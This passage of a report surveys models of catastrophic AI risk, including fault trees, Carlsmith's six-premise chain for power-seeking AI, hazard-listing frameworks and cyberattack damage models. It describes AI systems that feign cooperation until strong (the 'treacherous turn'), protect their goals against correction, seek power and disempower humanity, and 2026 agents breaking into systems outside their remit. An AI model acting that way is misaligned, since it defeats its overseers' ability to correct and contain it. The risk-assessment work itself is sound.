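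Barrett and Baum gave the events true-or-false values instead of probabilities because many of the parameters were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. Without probabilities, the tree can show which events a review board might affect, but not whether a review board would lower the risk more than safety research would.

### Bostrom and Goertzel in the same tree

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assigned numbers to three of the six conditions to compare Bostrom's views with those of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They inferred the numbers from what each man had written.

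One disagreement is whether people would notice an AI's bad goals in time. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Goertzel thinks an AI of middling intelligence would struggle to keep up such a complicated lie, so its bad values would show before it learned to hide them. The timing matters because an AI is easier to contain early.

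They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI values that people would endorse. Bostrom thinks it is very hard, because human values are far more complex than a goal such as calculating digits of pi. Goertzel considers it harder than teaching an AI most other concepts, but not extraordinarily hard. Finally, Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goals if they were changed. Goertzel thinks that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, which might or might not suit people.

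| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 when combined |

The weights in the last column are Baum and colleagues' own judgement of who is more likely to be right. For containment, the weighted figure is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. The figures for the other two conditions are 0.55 and 0.905, and the product of all three is about 0.25.

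The comparison between Bostrom and Goertzel is more useful than the total. Bostrom's figure for catastrophe is about five times Goertzel's. The difficulty of giving an AI safe goals accounts for a factor of 2.25, whether the AI would correct its own goals for 1.9, and the treacherous turn, the most dramatic part of the dispute, for only 1.2. If the inferred numbers are roughly right, research on how AI systems learn values would do more to settle the disagreement than research on whether they can deceive people. But the numbers are very uncertain, because Baum and colleagues simply assumed that the treacherous turn would change the probability of containment failure by 0.1.

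The totals are much weaker. Baum and colleagues set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1 without justification, although they thought it far from certain that anyone would create a seed AI. They expected 0.25 to be too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and noted that if both men are wrong, the answer could be almost anything. The weights also treat the three disagreements as independent. With equal weight on each man's view of each condition, the total is 0.26. Someone who thinks one of the two is right about everything, but can't tell which, should instead average the two men's totals, 0.51 and 0.10, to get about 0.31.

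Baum and colleagues also used the tree to examine confinement, such as cutting an AI off from the internet. Confinement makes containment failure less likely, but an isolated AI may have less opportunity to learn human values, which makes unsafe goals more likely. They did not estimate the size of either effect, but their figures can be used to calculate how large a cut in the chance of containment failure would guarantee a benefit. On Bostrom's figures, people already fail to make the goals safe with probability 0.9. Confinement can raise that by at most a ninth, so any cut of more than 10% would lower the overall risk. On Goertzel's figures, the probability could rise from 0.4 to 1, so only a cut of more than 60% would guarantee a benefit. This fits the two men's recommendations, since Bostrom has favoured strict isolation and Goertzel an open project.

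### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considers what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These AI systems are better than the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He is concerned that a system with the wrong objectives may try to gain power and resist correction, because power is useful for almost any objective. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

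The report asks whether this will lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
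| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 5. This grows until AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

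The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not say in the note which premises he had changed.

He gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without long-range planning or strategic awareness. On premise 3, he was unsure how often a system that would misbehave could still look attractive to deploy. Such a system might pretend to be safe, but only certain incentives would lead it to do so, and developers would be watching for it. Developers might also knowingly deploy a risky system because it was profitable or because a competitor was about to deploy one.

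Carlsmith expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, so premise 4 requires people to respond to them inadequately. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid losses on that scale. Premise 5 requires them to fail even after the damage has occurred. Carlsmith pointed out that nuclear accidents helped cause some countries to use much less nuclear power, and thought AI accidents might provoke a similar reaction. But he doubted that this reaction would be enough if capabilities rose quickly or if safe systems cost much more than risky ones.

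Carlsmith's argument is closer to a single path through an event tree than to a fault tree. It contains only one route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith treated his figure as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for cases that don't meet every premise, such as a laboratory building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and did not examine ways to lower the risk.

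### Which premises matter most

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turns the premises into an interactive model. Users set each of the six probabilities with a slider and see their product. The model also includes estimates from experts whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report. Users can choose which experts to include and give weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions about transformative technology.

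Martin and colleagues present such models as a way to estimate the value of policies, but their article does not test a policy or rank the premises. Halving any of the six probabilities halves the total, so a ranking depends on how far each could plausibly move. Part of that ranking can be calculated by treating each premise in turn as certain. Carlsmith's total would rise from 5% to about 13% for premise 3 or 5, about 8% for premise 1 or 4, 6.4% for premise 2, and only 5.4% for premise 6. His conclusion therefore depends most on how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power (premise 3) and on whether people could recover after a disaster (premise 5).

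The reviewers' estimates for premise 1 were spread almost evenly across the whole range, but nearly all of them gave premise 6 a probability close to 1. Martin and colleagues report that the median chance of catastrophe implied by the reviewers' estimates is 9.15%. They also fitted a distribution to the estimates for each premise and multiplied random draws from the six distributions. Half of the results were below 1%, and about a tenth were above 15%.

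Adding uncertainty about the premises can lower the median estimate of risk without changing the mean, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catastrophe needs two premises, and an analyst thinks the right probability for each is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal confidence. The product is then 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 or 0.64. The median is 0.16, but the mean is 0.25, the same as if the analyst had used 0.5 for both premises. When Martin and colleagues added uncertainty to Carlsmith's own numbers, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75% while the mean hardly changed. Because the mean is the appropriate figure for most decisions, they concluded that the apparent fall in risk was an illusion.

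The effect also reverses if the argument is about what survival requires, so that the same uncertainty makes catastrophe seem more likely. If humanity survives only by solving two problems, with the same uncertainty about each, the median chance of survival is 0.16 and the median chance of catastrophe is 0.84.

Drawing the probabilities independently is a real problem, however. In the small example, suppose the two probabilities are always equal, either both 0.2 or both 0.8. Their product is then 0.04 or 0.64, and its mean rises from 0.25 to 0.34. Similarly, someone who is wrong about how hard it is to control an AI system's objectives may also be wrong about the chance of stopping it later. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such links probably exist but did not include them.

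Researchers who discussed the model at a workshop questioned its premises. They thought a trillion dollars of damage was an odd milestone for a takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, which might do little visible damage until it was complete. Some wanted to split premise 3 into the difficulty of building safe systems and the likelihood of building unsafe ones. They also pointed out that premise 3 can be true even if some developers build safe systems, which might help defend against the unsafe ones. Anyone estimating premises 4 and 5 therefore has to combine cases with and without these safe systems into one number.

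### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of Carlsmith's figure often mention the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They worry that dividing an event into enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. If an analyst never goes above 90% for any one step, the overall probability is at most 53% with six steps and 35% with ten, whatever the evidence. In the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), one commenter guessed that this explained much of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and their own.

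Multiplying the probabilities is correct if they are properly conditional. The errors come from treating optional steps as necessary and from failing to imagine the world in which the earlier steps have already happened. To estimate premise 5, for example, a person has to imagine that AI systems have already caused over a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Damage on that scale would reveal a lot about how dangerous the systems are and how well people have dealt with them, which an estimate based on today's world would not reflect.

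In his report, Carlsmith agreed that people might fail to update on earlier premises, that more premises might push the answer down, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise were false. He replied that the alternatives have biases too, since compressing an argument into one or two steps can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do require many conditions. He made the same point in the forum discussion.

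He also checked his answer by merging the six premises into three, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, since he already knew the longer version's result and had tried to keep the two consistent.

A better test is what happens when somebody else uses the short version. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%:

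| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity, at the scale of an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | about 5% | 77% |

Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the fallacy. But he and Carlsmith used the same three premises, so the number of steps cannot explain the seventeenfold difference between their estimates. The last premise contributes most to the difference, with Soares's figure nearly five times Carlsmith's. Soares thinks that a sufficiently capable AI could invent a decisive technology mostly by thinking, and that the ability to do so may arrive abruptly. He argues that a design that is 90% finished does not have 90%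 of the effect. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually improve gradually. The first aeroplanes, for example, flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time before they could cross the Atlantic. He found it more plausible that one generation of AI models might be much better at thinking than the last.

Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected to Carlsmith's choice of outcome. Carlsmith asks whether humanity will suffer a catastrophe, whereas Lifland would ask whether it will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought Carlsmith's question might bias people toward low estimates of the risk. Lifland's question might just as easily bias them toward high ones, because a list of everything that must go right leaves out the ways people could cope when something goes wrong. A fault tree has the same problem when an analyst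 is unsure whether a gate should be AND or OR.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters to assess the report, and its survey included a question about the fallacy, according to Carlsmith's page *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, last updated in 2023. Asking people about a bias does not remove it, but comparing groups that work through the steps with groups that estimate the outcome directly would show how large it is. Analysts of AI-assisted cyberattacks face the same choice between these two methods.

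### Whether the numbers are too precise

Other critics object to giving numbers at all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk, so experts who give a probability are often guessing. Lohn recommends that policymakers also use methods that describe uncertainty without probabilities.

Carlsmith would accept much of this. When he replaced his six estimates with low and high ones, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He said the premises were too imprecise for real forecasting. He also worried that detailed stories about the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. He gave numbers because readers would have learned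 even less about what he believed from a phrase such as "significant risk".

The numbers make it easier to see that Carlsmith and Soares differ much more about what happens after deployment than about when advanced AI will arrive. They are much less useful for setting a limit on risk. A regulator that tolerated a 2% chance of catastrophe would reach a different conclusion using Carlsmith's low estimates than using his central one, and there are no past takeovers to check the estimates against.

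### Loss-of-control models in 2026

Researchers have not produced a widely accepted numerical model to replace these two. SaferAI, a research organisation that builds numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, takes a more qualitative approach to loss of control. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, focuses on a system's deployment context (what an organisation uses it for), affordances (which tools and connections it has) and permissions (what its operators allow it to do).

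These factors are much easier to observe than an AI system's goals. A company can list which of its AI agents can send money or change software, and it can decide now whether to remove that access. Such a list does not give the probability of a takeover. Limits on access belong under containment in Barrett and Baum's tree, and they would mainly affect premises 3 and 4 in Carlsmith's chain.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems outside those they were supposed to work in. Analysts could in principle treat these incidents as precursors, as nuclear analysts do with events that took a plant part of the way to core damage. No published model of loss of control appears to use them this way.

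To estimate a rate, an analyst would need to know how many agents had similar tools and access but stayed within their limits. Incident reports do not include this number, so developers would have to record it. The analyst would also need to decide how far each incident progressed toward a takeover. An agent that breaks into a system to finish its assigned task has escaped a restriction, but it may not aim to keep power afterwards. Counting every break-in as a failed takeover would exaggerate the risk, but excluding them all would discard the only direct evidence about containment.

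Even with a good count of incidents, an analyst might not be able to tell whether total risk had gone up or down. In Carlsmith's argument, an incident can make premise 3 more likely by showing that developers deploy systems they cannot fully control, but it can also make premises 4 and 5 less likely if it leads developers to fix the problem before the damage is large. The analyst would therefore have to track what developers changed after each incident and whether the same kind of failure happened again.

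## A framework for listing AI hazards and tracing their pathways

Barrett and Baum, like Carlsmith, started from a catastrophe they already had in mind. Someone assessing a particular AI system, such as a developer about to release one, must first decide which harms to analyse. Wisakanto and colleagues built their framework, "PRA for AI", to help with this. In its spreadsheet workbook, assessors go through a list of the system's features, write scenarios in which each feature contributes to harm, and rate every scenario for severity and likelihood. The framework favours breadth over depth because its designers would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

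### Scanning a system for hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues call the features "aspects" and divide them into four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as reason, plan or act without supervision.
- Domain knowledge is its expertise in high-risk subjects, such as software engineering or the life sciences.
- Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, including its tools and the rules on who may use it.
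- Impact domains are the parts of the world that suffer the harm: individuals, society and the biosphere.

A harm starts from capabilities, domain knowledge or affordances and ends in an impact domain. These categories are divided into ten groups and about 60 aspects, with example hazards listed under them. Assessors have to add hazards that fit their own system. They can find these hazards in incident databases, in specialist catalogues or by asking experts.

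For each aspect, assessors carry out a "bottleneck analysis". They hold everything else in the system fixed, suppose this aspect reaches its highest plausible level, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider harms from competence, where a system succeeds at something people don't want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. A system that plans well but overlooks side effects can cause both at once. Standard measures such as accuracy are better at revealing incompetence, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms.

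A deeper assessment also looks at how pairs of aspects interact. For example, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity is more dangerous in a system that also has privileged access to a network. Assessing pairs takes a lot of work, since ten groups form 45 pairs and 60 aspects form 1,770. For combinations of three or more, assessors work from threats that people have already observed or imagined instead of trying every possibility.

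### Tracing a failed emergency response

Assessors can trace a pathway by forward chaining from an aspect of the system, often with an event tree, or by backward chaining from a harm, often with a fault tree.

The harms that Wisakanto and colleagues mention include preventable deaths after an AI system causes or worsens a failure of emergency response, and disruption after AI causes a power grid to fail. They do not fully trace either harm back to its causes, but their categories can be used to trace a case that combines them. Suppose an emergency service uses an AI system to rank incoming calls by urgency. During a long power cut, the system ranks some urgent calls too low, and ambulances arrive too late.

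For these deaths to occur, the system must misjudge the calls, its ranking must take effect without anyone's approval, and the staff must be unable to take over in time. Each condition leads back to an aspect and to a decision that somebody could take differently:

| Condition | Aspect behind it | Decision that could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The system misjudges calls during a power cut | Capability: a poor grasp of how a power cut affects people | Test it on simulated power cuts before using it |
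| Its ranking takes effect without approval | Affordance: control over dispatch | Have a dispatcher check the calls it ranks low |
| Staff cannot take over in time | Impact domain: an emergency service that depends on the system | Keep enough trained staff and practise working without it |

An AND gate joins the three conditions, so removing any one of them would prevent these deaths. Forward chaining from the same aspects can reveal related harms. For example, an assessor who starts from the system's poor understanding of power cuts might realise that it would perform just as badly in a flood.

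Wisakanto and colleagues also list 26 "propagation operators", which describe how harm can spread or grow from one step to the next. Three apply to the emergency calls. "Compounding" covers harms that appear only when something else has also gone wrong, in this case the power supply. "Correlation" covers errors that many users or copies of a system make together, so if several cities use the same system, one storm could disrupt them all. "Entrainment" covers growing dependence, as when dispatchers get out of practice because the system does their work.

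Assessors can use each operator to think of a new version of the pathway to assess. Despite their name, the operators are not mathematical. Assessors usually have to judge the size of each effect from similar past events, because validated models of such social effects are rare.

### Severity and likelihood bands

To estimate how likely a scenario is, assessors break it into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for misuse:

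P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula allows each step to depend on the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 0.5 probability of being able to help attackers disable a power grid. If it can, the probability that somebody uses it this way within a year is 0.05, and if they do, the probability that at least 700 people die is 0.02. The result is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. For a malfunction such as the misjudged calls, an assessor would replace the misuse term with the probability that an emergency service relies on the system.

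Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood levels instead of giving exact figures like these. Level 8 runs from 1 in 10 up to certainty, level 7 runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and each lower level down to level 1 covers likelihoods ten times smaller than the level above it. The 1 in 2,000 figure falls in level 5, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

The bands avoid false precision about each step, but the uncertainty grows when the steps' probabilities are multiplied. In the grid example, the first probability is in level 8 and the other two are in level 7. An assessor who knew only those levels could conclude that the product lies between 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 and 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That thousandfold range covers levels 4, 5 and 6, so recording only level 5 for the whole scenario would hide most of the uncertainty.

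Test results can narrow the range for some steps. For instance, if testers bypass a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, an assessor can use this as partial evidence of how likely a real attacker is to succeed. The assessor also has to consider how closely the test resembled real conditions.

Severity has six levels, each defined by several kinds of harm, including deaths and financial damage:

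| Severity level | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more |
| 3. Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more |

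The damage figure for level 4 looks like a mistake. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate one death with $10 million. At that rate, the level 4 threshold would be $400 billion. An assessor who used the printed figure would rate a $100 billion loss one level too high. The job-loss thresholds contain a similar mistake, falling from 12 million people at level 4 to 15,000 at level 5.

### The report card

The workbook converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The grid scenario, with at least 700 deaths, has severity level 3. At likelihood level 5, its risk level is 4. The risk level would be 3 at likelihood level 4 and 5 at likelihood level 6.

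Very different risks can have the same risk level. A scenario with at least 20 deaths has risk level 5 if its probability is above 1 in 10, and so does a scenario with at least 3.5 million deaths if its probability is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence for the same reason. The workbook therefore also produces a table that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, along with a log of the reasoning behind every estimate.

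The report card shows the highest risk level found in each group of aspects, with separate columns for single aspects, interactions and propagation, and one overall maximum. It also regroups the scenarios under six kinds of social breakdown, including critical infrastructure failure and governance breakdown.

Using the maximum prevents a severe scenario from being hidden by an average. However, a system with one scenario at level 5 gets the same score as a system with fifty. Adding a scenario can raise the score but never lower it, so a thorough team will tend to report more risk than a careless one. When members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, they adopt the highest well-justified estimate, which raises scores further. Two report cards are therefore comparable only if the assessments were equally deep. To help with comparison, each assessment carries a code that identifies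 which of eleven protocols the team followed.

Wisakanto and colleagues report no trial of the framework on a real AI system. Risk specialists who reviewed it particularly liked how it breaks up complex scenarios, records uncertainty and combines forward and backward chaining. They asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. The workbook was an alpha version in initial user testing. This evidence doesn't show whether two teams would score the same system similarly, and the designers rate PRA "low" for enforcing objectivity. A simple first test would be to have several teams assess one system separately.

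### Khlaaf's objection to hardware methods

Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that methods from hardware safety, including fault trees, are unsuitable for AI. These methods assume that parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software fails systematically, because of design faults that remain until someone changes the design. Machine learning adds a difficulty because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Analyzing parts separately can also miss failures that emerge only from the whole system.

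In the emergency-call example, a second copy of the call-ranking system would be useless as a backup because it would misjudge the same calls.

Wisakanto and colleagues concede much of this argument, though they don't mention Khlaaf by name. They agree that a modern AI system is hard to break into parts with known failure rates, and that it may fail in ways that no diagram shows. So they list aspects instead of parts, and use fault trees for the steps of a scenario.

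A systematic fault can have a meaningful probability of causing harm even though the fault itself isn't random, because people are uncertain about when the conditions that trigger it will occur. For example, if a system fails in every long power cut, analysts can estimate how often it will fail from how often long power cuts happen. But they can't do this for a fault whose trigger they don't know, and an AI system may have many such faults.

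Khlaaf recommends assessing each AI system within an "operational design domain", a term from automated driving for the specific conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf considers the risks of a general-purpose AI model intractable to assess without such limits, because the model has too many possible uses.

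This approach would suit an emergency service, which knows what it wants the system to do and can test it under those conditions. It is less suitable for the developer of a general-purpose model, whose customers will find uses the developer never considered. It also offers limited protection against misuse, since attackers have no reason to stay within the intended domain. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors record the intended uses but also look for harms beyond them, which makes the list of possible hazards much longer and harder to complete.

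### Mapping six known catastrophes

One way to keep the list manageable is to begin with the catastrophes that people already discuss. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, examines six:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- sudden loss of control over AI
- gradual loss of control over AI
- environmental damage
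- geopolitical conflict

For each of the six kinds of catastrophe, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of an example pathway. For weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The flowcharts contain no probabilities. They can help a reader find points in a known pathway where someone could intervene, but they can't identify kinds of catastrophe beyond these six.

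Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, which are more useful for finding gaps. Three are whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from competence or failure, and whether humans, AI or both cause it. The other four are whether one agent or several are involved, whether the chain of causes is linear, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from one. With three options for who causes the harm and two for each other dimension, there are 192 combinations. An assessor could look for combinations that no listed risk fits, such as accidental harm from several interacting AI systems that fail.

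The labels depend on judgement, however. Chin classes weapons risk as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those involved in the activity, though most victims of an attack would be outsiders.

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) found gaps of this kind in the AI developer Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and since replaced. The policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model". This definition excluded harms that arise when attackers combine several models that are each safe alone, as well as indirect harms, such as a war made more likely by an AI arms race.

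The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues covers indirect harms through its propagation operators. It is weaker on harms from several AI systems together, because an assessment centres on one system. The researchers say there is a crucial need for better methods of finding failures that are correlated across systems.

### Scenarios written for underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to extend the list of hazards. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Writing scenarios moves some unimagined events into the imagined group before they happen.

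This approach follows an American terrorism insurance programme, which sends insurers a detailed account of an imaginary attack, including its time, place and weather, and asks them to estimate their losses. For AI, an agency would write a similar account of a catastrophe, setting out which people and machines act, what they do and in what order. Carpenter and colleagues particularly value accounts that include a choice that would have prevented the catastrophe, because such a choice shows where policy could intervene.

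The agency then sends the story to the underwriters, who estimate how likely it is to happen over a given period and how much it would cost, and revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and writes a new story.

The estimates go into a loss model borrowed from insurance. In its simplest form, the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

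where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Both are random. Over many years, the average annual loss is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each. If one kind of attack happened once in 200 years on average and cost $40 billion each time, the average loss would be $200 million a year.

Suppose that a second kind of catastrophe, which nobody has imagined, would occur once in 1,000 years and cost $1 trillion. It would add $1 billion a year, so the true average would be $1.2 billion, six times the estimate. Better data on the first kind of attack would do nothing to correct the error. (All of these figures are invented.)

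The full model adds a steady trend and small random fluctuations to represent ordinary gains and losses, while catastrophes appear as sudden drops. Analysts can model different kinds of catastrophe separately and add the results, as long as they don't count the same event twice. The average loss must also be finite, which excludes cases where rare losses are so large that no average exists.

The simple version also assumes that catastrophes occur at a constant rate and that their sizes are independent of one another. Neither assumption fits AI well, because new AI models change what attackers can do, and one successful attack may inspire others or lead to better defences. Carpenter and colleagues extend the model to risks that change over time.

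They conclude from the model that the people who write the stories should work independently of the people who estimate the probabilities. They also expect the process to curb excessive pessimism by limiting the weight people give to elaborate stories about implausible events. Each added detail tends to make a story more convincing, but it also makes the story less probable, because that detail has to be true as well. Someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe believable is probably a poor judge of its likelihood. Separation may also help the writers, who might drop their strangest ideas if they had to defend the probabilities themselves.

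The amount of detail makes it hard for the underwriters to assign a probability. An attack on a particular street corner on a particular morning has a probability of almost zero, so they need to know how wide a class of attacks the story represents. Insurers in the terrorism exercise avoid this problem because they mainly have to report losses. Carpenter and colleagues recognise the importance of knowing which details are enough to estimate severity and frequency, but they do not settle the question when they introduce the method.

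### Estimating how much is missing

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot fully address risks nobody has thought of, and that its ready-made examples may discourage assessors from looking for unusual risks.

Comparing lists written by separate teams may still show roughly how many scenarios are missing, as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose two teams each list 40 scenarios and 20 appear on both lists, so that together they have found 60. The first team found half of the second team's scenarios, which suggests that it finds about half of all there are. The total would then be about 80, with about 20 still unlisted.

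The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to think of. But people who study AI risk read many of the same papers and tend to think of the same catastrophes. Their lists would overlap more than independent lists would, so the calculation would underestimate how many scenarios are missing.

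## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI modelled nine kinds of cyberattack rather than trying to list every hazard, and estimated the yearly damage from each with and without help from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it. The researchers began with cyberattacks because AI was already making them more dangerous and the harm is fairly easy to express in money.

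The method has six steps. The analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, pick measurements of AI ability, ask experts how the factors change with that ability, and combine the answers.

### Choosing the scenarios

Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a vector, or type of attack. Murray and colleagues classify actors on a five-level scale of "operational capacity" (OC) from the research organisation RAND. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend, OC3 is a group of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The targets come from official American and British lists of critical sectors. With help from experts, the researchers adapted the vectors from the categories in a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

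These categories allow 560 combinations. The researchers removed unrealistic ones, such as an amateur attacking a power grid, and ones that closely resembled each other. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Nine remained:

| Scenario | Attacker | Typical target |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Small or medium-sized business |
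| Data theft and extortion | OC2 | Small or medium-sized organisation with sensitive data |
| Theft and sale of login details | OC2 | Small or medium-sized business |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Bank, retailer or telecoms company |
| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Firm with 75 to 250 employees |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Firm with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| Sabotage, small utility | OC4 | Regional electricity distributor |
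| Sabotage, large utility | OC4 | Electricity distributor serving several states |
| Espionage | OC5 | Large aerospace and weapons contractor |

In the ransomware scenarios, criminals lock a firm's files, steal copies and demand payment. The paired scenarios are meant to show whether AI lets the same criminals attack larger and better-defended victims.

The models measure all harm in dollars, so they do not separately count deaths or injuries, such as those caused by a hospital losing power. Their results also do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, because the researchers often had to narrow a scenario before they could estimate it.

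### How the factors compound

For each scenario, the formula for a year's expected damage is

expected damage = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 actors each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The 1,000 attempts lead to 20 successes and $20 million of damage. If AI raises all four factors by half, 150 actors make 15 attempts each, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1.5 million of damage. The total rises to about $101 million, roughly five times as much, because the four increases multiply.

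The probability of success is itself a product of the chances of succeeding at each step of the attack. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad "tactics". These include initial access (getting into a network), privilege escalation (gaining more control within it) and lateral movement (spreading to other computers). The researchers work backwards from a successful attack and include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. If there are five such steps and the attacker has a 46% chance at each one after succeeding at the one before, the attack succeeds about 2% of the time. If each chance rises to 50%, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time.

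The nine models each use a simple chain of steps instead of a full attack tree, which would show the possible routes through a particular network. A tree would have required data on particular networks, which is scarce, and many more estimates from the experts. The chain loses some detail because each step either succeeds or fails. An intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts as successful, even though the traces may make later steps harder.

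### From benchmark scores to risk

The researchers first estimated baseline risk, the risk if attackers had no help from AI. They used past attack rates, case studies and reports from police, government agencies and security companies. This evidence is patchy because attackers rarely publicize their failures, and victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation or never notice it.

One expert reviewed each baseline model. To test the value of such a review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is good evidence that he was reading critically but does not show that the other nine were right. A reviewer who starts from a finished model may also accept a number he would not have chosen himself.

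The next task was to estimate uplift, the increase over baseline caused by access to an AI system. Controlled trials comparing attackers with and without AI would be the most direct evidence, but nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's spies or of an AI system that does not exist yet. SaferAI therefore relies on key risk indicators, which people can measure and use to estimate a factor in the model.

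For indicators, the researchers considered about two dozen benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and rejected most of them. Many consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system to mark the answers. They kept two:

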